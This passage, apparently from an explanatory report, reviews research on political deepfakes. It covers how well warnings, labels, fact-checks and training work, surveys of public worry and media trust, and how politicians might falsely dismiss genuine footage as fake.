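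The fake videos also influenced people who accepted the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the face swap with a specific warning agreed that it was a deepfake, but 28 of them still judged the official guilty because of what he said in it. The third experiment used a generated video instead of a face swap, and half of those who knew it was fake relied on it in the same way.

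However, the official is a fictional character, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Some may have treated it as a clue in a story, much as a film audience accepts that a character committed the crime shown on screen. Voters know much more about a presidential candidate, but they may know about as little of a council candidate as participants knew of the official.

### What a label can and can't do

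*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments with 1,250 British people in each. In a generated video, a woman claims she saw a local politician drive away from a hit-and-run crash. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake, and was therefore likely to be false, reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but not to the level found among people who had seen no video. The team then added a voiceover describing the woman as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the voiceover only halved the video's effect.

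People who had seen the warning considered the voiceover less reliable too. That may be harmless when the voiceover belongs to the fake, but it would be a problem if a label on one clip made viewers doubt the news report around it.

The warnings in these experiments stood alone on the screen for at least five seconds. Political ads seldom display them so prominently. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) notes that many voters might miss the tiny label on the Republican video of James Talarico. Laws that require a label but don't require it to be noticeable probably achieve less than the experiments suggest.

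The wording of a label matters too, because "made with AI" doesn't tell the reader that anything is false. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the writer, even though most participants believed the label. The result is sensible, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. An advertiser who wants to comply with the law and still persuade people may therefore be content with an AI label.

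Neither experiment used real campaign ads. In the closest test, by the American political consultants' foundation, AI disclaimers lowered trust in the videos that carried them, including real ones. A label can therefore protect voters from a fake, but it can also damage trust in a genuine video if applied by mistake.

The effect of a warning also depends on whether viewers trust whoever issues it. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* concludes that a warning doesn't enable people to find a video's flaws themselves. They have to take the issuer's word that the video is fake, and they may dismiss the warning as politically biased. A candidate's supporters have a reason to do so if a platform flags a clip that hurts the opponent.

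Fact-checks may help because they give reasons, but the benefit isn't guaranteed. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) found in an experiment with 2,085 people that journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage that fake scandal videos did to a politician's reputation. In the experiment involving Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, however, the fact-check repaired none of the damage.

Another option is to teach people what to look for. One of the researchers behind a study of such training writes in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. A warning alone, by contrast, makes people suspicious without helping them tell which videos to suspect. But training is only worthwhile if it also leaves people willing to believe genuine videos, and a score for spotting fakes doesn't measure that.

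### Worry is easier to measure than lost trust

*Don't Panic Yet* cites a 2024 survey of eight countries, including Brazil, Japan, Britain and the United States, in which 84% of people said they were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. By 2026 American voters had specific cases to object to, and nearly all voters in the consultants' survey rejected faking an opponent's words.

Neither survey shows whether anyone has stopped believing genuine video. People can worry that fakes will fool others while still trusting what they see themselves, and they can disapprove of a fake ad without doubting the evening news. Warnings about deepfakes may also cause some of the worry.

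The experiments that measured trust found little change. In Schiff and colleagues' work, a politician's false claim of fakery didn't lower trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but an apology probably raises trust by confirming that the journalists were right. Grohmann and colleagues found no effect on trust in the media either. Participants who thought the genuine clip was manipulated trusted the media less, with a correlation of −0.20, but distrust of the media could just as easily have led them to doubt the clip.

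A single false claim in a ten-minute survey is a poor test of what years of fakes might do. In the groups where the politician stayed silent, 28% of participants trusted the media in February 2021 and 23% in November 2022. But these were different people, recruited in different ways, and they had many other reasons to distrust the media. To detect a slow decline in trust, researchers would have to question the same people for years and show them some genuine clips each time.

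Researchers would also have to be careful how they ask, because asking people whether a video is fake is itself a kind of warning. People were far less suspicious of genuine videos when Groh and colleagues let them write down whatever came to mind than when the teams led by Shykula and Sarfraz asked them to decide whether clips were real, though the videos and participants also differed.

### Disowning a blunder that millions saw

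A candidate who makes a real blunder in a national debate would struggle to dismiss the clip as a deepfake. Millions of people saw it live, the opponent and the moderators were in the room, and anyone can compare the clip with the broadcast. Most experiments with video suggest that the claim would help the candidate little even without those witnesses. People who watched the debate also already know the footage, unlike the German participants, who saw two unknown politicians.

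The candidate doesn't need to persuade everyone, though. Some of Trump's supporters called his concession video fake even though it came from Trump himself. In the American experiments, the only version of the lie that worked against video blamed political opponents. That was just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been strong. The weeks after a debate are probably similar.

Instead of denying that the moment happened, a more careful candidate could say that somebody had slowed the clip down or altered a few words. People who watched live will remember a stumble, but few will remember the exact sentence. Cheapfakes of this kind exist, so the claim isn't absurd, and the candidate may only need to leave voters unsure.

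Genuine answers do not necessarily sound more genuine than fake ones. *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in which people found a machine's debate answers more authentic and relevant than politicians' real ones. A voter who goes by what sounds right could mistake a real but halting, confused reply for a badly made fake.

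The protection a live audience gives also fades over time. Romney's promise was eighteen years old when the participants saw it, and few of them are likely to have watched a debate for governor of Massachusetts. Campaigns like to use old debate clips because the politician has since changed position, which is also why this one was useful to the researchers. A candidate for a town council may be able to deny a recording as early as the next morning, because "that's a deepfake" is hard to disprove if forty people were in the hall and the only recording comes from the opponent's brother.
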